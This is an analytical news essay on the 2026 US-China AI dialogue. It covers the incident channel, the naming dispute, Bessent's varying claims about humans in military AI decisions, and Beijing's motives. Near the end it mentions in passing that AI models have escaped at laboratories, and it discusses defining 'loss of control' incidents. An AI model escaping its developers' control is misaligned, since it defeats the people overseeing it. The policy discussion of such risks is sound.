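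The first AI talks of Trump's second term took place the weekend before Xi's visit to Washington, during the eighth round of trade consultations. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry called them the first AI dialogue under the trade mechanism. According to 聯合新聞網, vice premier He Lifeng and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led the talks, which covered AI's possible risks and its public benefits. The two sides agreed to set up a channel for major AI emergencies and to meet again in the fourth quarter.

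The officials in Geneva were diplomats, security staff and technology regulators, whereas He and Bessent negotiate tariffs. The two are more senior, so they can settle more on the spot. But they can also trade a concession on AI safety for one on soybeans or chips, and neither runs a body that tests models.

Xi was in Washington from September 23 to 25. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), a bulletin issued the next day, reported that China and the US had agreed to set up a communication channel for AI-related incidents and an AI dialogue on "risks and benefits", with the next round in November. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the White House announced much the same, but that it was not clear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other.

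The leaders' own remarks differed more. Xi said AI must develop under human control, while Trump had repeatedly dismissed fears that it could threaten humanity, according to ChinaTechNews' *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026). Trump also said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead. Four days after the visit, Beijing publicly committed to more talks, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

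### One dialogue, two names

Washington announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", while Beijing announced a "China-US AI Dialogue". Trump considers "artificial intelligence" a poor name and wrote after the talks that Xi, like almost everyone else, seemed to prefer "super intelligence". The White House reported that both sides had agreed to use the term "super intelligence".

China's foreign ministry responded politely to the new term but did not adopt it. The Indian newspaper Mint quotes an unnamed spokesperson as saying that Beijing "respects the US side's wording" and that all parties could discuss the question as the technology develops. China's laws and plans all use 人工智能 (artificial intelligence), and the Party settles such phrases in advance, so Xi was unlikely to change one at the White House.

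The American name is also confusing, because Trump uses it for everything from chatbots to drones. Taken literally, the name would mean that the two governments had agreed to discuss machines that could outwit humanity, but their announcements mention only risks, benefits and incidents.

### Shenzhen, November 19, 2026

Speaking in New York on November 10 about what he expected from the next summit, Bessent said he wanted the US and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, according to the Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also wanted to prevent misunderstandings between the two systems.

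Xi and Trump met for about an hour in Shenzhen during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi asked for more communication and coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that it "always remains under human control". This request takes up one sentence, between passages on drug control and online fraud and a passage on Taiwan. Xinhua reported no reply from Trump on AI and did not mention model testing.

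Elsewhere at the summit, Trump opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI and said the technology was almost completely good but had some bad elements that people had to watch, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026) presents the two leaders' approaches as opposites.

The next day Trump sounded more accommodating. Frudd (2026) reports in *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* (Epoch Times) that Trump announced some "joint guardrails" with Xi and told Fox News that both leaders wanted moderate regulations for safety. Trump's two positions are compatible if he objects to global bodies but not to a bilateral deal. Xi wants global rules with the United Nations in a leading role, so the two may agree more about guardrails than about who should write them. Neither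 government has published the guardrails.

### Bessent's claim about military decisions

On November 20 Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed on human involvement in military decisions that use AI, and counted this among the trip's major achievements. His description of the limit changed as he spoke, according to the quotes in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report. He first said that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" AI makes, then that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions", and finally that no major military operation should be launched without a human.

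These rules are very different. If a general ordered an attack and a drone then picked its own targets, this would break the first rule, might break the second and would satisfy the third.

China's published account of the meeting does not confirm the claim. VOA notes that no written statement released after the talks included the agreement, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how it would work or be monitored. Bessent may have reported a real exchange that Beijing preferred to keep private, or he may have taken Xi's usual sentence about human control to cover weapons. That is a natural reading, but it goes further than anything Xi has said in public.

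China is willing to address military AI in joint written statements with other countries. The Egyptian site elbalad.news, citing the South China Morning Post, reports that a joint statement by the Chinese and Dutch foreign ministers in late November backed multilateral governance of military AI and a role for the United Nations. The statement supports making rules in general but does not require a human in any particular decision. If Xi had been ready to publish the stricter commitment, his officials could have added a few words to the Shenzhen readout.

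Both armed forces have reasons to keep such a promise vague. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that the Chinese military wants AI so that it can decide and act faster than its adversaries. He warned that without clear limits, commanders under pressure could come to rely on the AI's recommendations. A human would still be involved in every decision, but the AI would in effect make it. In September the American defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, so the United States is also moving towards faster machines.

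### Did the November round take place?

聯合新聞網 reported on November 21 that the two sides had confirmed November 27 for the next AI dialogue and that officials were preparing it under the trade mechanism. Three days later, Gilad Abiri (2026) wrote in *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, a commentary for the Chinese news group Caixin, that the dialogue was still due that month.

By early December neither government appeared to have announced that the round had taken place. WPXI's *China pushes back after US warns of growing risks for American firms*, an Associated Press report of December 1 on the state of relations, does not mention it. In September, by contrast, Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) publicised the first talks almost at once. Officials may have met quietly or put the round off until Trump and Xi meet at the G20 summit in Miami in December. Washington could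 also argue that the Shenzhen meeting was the promised exchange, since Bessent had said the meeting would advance the dialogue.

A postponement would not be surprising. Washington had just restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips, and Beijing accused it of violating the leaders' understandings.

### How firm the undertakings are

| Undertaking | Who has confirmed it | How binding | What outsiders can check |
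|---|---|---|---|
| Government talks on AI (November 2023) | Both | Political promise | Whether they met: once, in Geneva |
| Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons (November 2024) | Both | Political promise | Almost nothing, because launch procedures are secret |
| AI dialogue (September 2026) | Both, under different names | Political promise with a date | Whether a round takes place |
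| Channel for AI incidents (September 2026) | Both | Political promise; terms unpublished | Whether it opens, but perhaps not whether anyone uses it |
| Exchange of testing practices (November 2026) | Bessent, as an expectation | None so far | Whether either side publishes anything |
| Humans in military decisions (November 2026) | Bessent, in an interview | Unclear | Nothing, until someone defines "major" and "involved" |

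Promises about meetings are the easiest to check, and promises that would limit what an army does are the hardest. A promise can be checked even if it isn't legally binding. In September 2015 Xi and Barack Obama agreed that neither government would carry out or knowingly support the hacking of companies for their trade secrets. Security firms could count intrusions on their customers' networks, and they reported a fall the following year. American officials later accused China of breaking the promise. Nobody outside the two governments could check a promise about nuclear command or battlefield software in this way.

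### Concern or diplomacy?

The best reason to think that Xi is worried is that he raised human control with Trump in Washington and again in Shenzhen, although Trump has little patience for the subject and Xi could have pleased him more by leaving it out. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, published by Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, describes a more specific agenda than Xi's speeches do. Citing a person involved on the Chinese side, it says the talks should settle which model behaviour counts as severe loss of control, which incidents each side must report and how quickly, and what the consequences are for failing to report them. These duties would also bind Chinese laboratories, which is more than a show of goodwill requires.

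The diplomatic explanation better accounts for the timing and setting. AI talks restarted as part of a trade negotiation, and Xi lists AI among the areas where the two countries can get along. The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* notes that he has a reason to want calm relations before the 2027 Party congress. The talks also present China as America's only equal in AI, which suits Beijing whether or not they make AI models safer.

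Chips have come up alongside AI safety since Geneva, and Beijing has a lot at stake. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, forecast that rented overseas data centres would supply nearly a third of China's advanced computing power by the end of 2027. On December 4, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun was still attacking export controls as a "technological iron curtain", according to Anews' *China warns against tech iron curtain of export controls* (2026).

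If Beijing were using the AI talks mainly as leverage against those controls, it should have suspended the talks in November, as it suspended nuclear arms control talks with Washington in July 2024 over American weapons sales to Taiwan. But after the new chip rules, Xi still met Trump and asked for more coordination on AI, and on November 24 the commerce ministry extended its pause on export curbs for minerals that chipmakers need. Unless Beijing cancelled the November 27 round of talks, this counts against the leverage explanation. It fits very well with a wish for stable relations, and a leader worried about AI would also act this way.

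The vague undertakings are weak evidence of Xi's motives, because an agreement can be no stronger than the more reluctant side allows. Trump's resistance to regulation would have kept the terms loose even if Xi had wanted strict ones. According to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told AFP that Trump's confidence in America's lead gives him room to approve talks, but that an AI arms control treaty is very unlikely in the foreseeable future.

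### What would settle it

A working incident channel would be a start. The same article quotes the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who asked how either government could assure the other that it was not attacking if AI agents got into sensitive infrastructure. The channel would help only if officials on both sides answered calls. China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, although the two militaries had had a hotline for years.

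Governments can also only pass on what laboratories tell them, and Chinese reporting duties have the gap already described. California requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state. This is perhaps one reason state senator Jerry McNerney told Yuyuan Tantian that California could move before Washington does.

A joint definition of an incident would be harder to reach. Stephen Wu, who runs an investment fund, asked AFP whether it would cover a stolen model, an intrusion that used AI, or a market crash. The two governments have opposite interests in how it is defined. Most of the escapes companies have made public happened at American laboratories, so a definition limited to escapes would leave Washington doing most of the reporting. Bessent says Chinese models are behind the AI attacks he sees, so including hacking would turn attention to China. Accepting both kinds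 of incident would place Beijing under an obligation that could embarrass it.

Whether Xi agrees to exchange test results would reveal the most about his priorities. Governments can share the best practices that Bessent mentioned without disclosing how dangerous any model is, because these are methods. Abiri thinks the dialogue should now turn to what developers must do before they release a system, and test results would show whether they had done it. Outsiders can already examine the models that Chinese companies publish, as Britain's AI Security Institute did with Kimi K3, so the useful results would be those for unreleased models. Those results would show Washington how close Chinese laboratories are to the frontier, and an alarming result could give it a reason to tighten chip controls. A leader who valued the talks mainly for diplomacy or access to chips would therefore have a strong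 reason to refuse.
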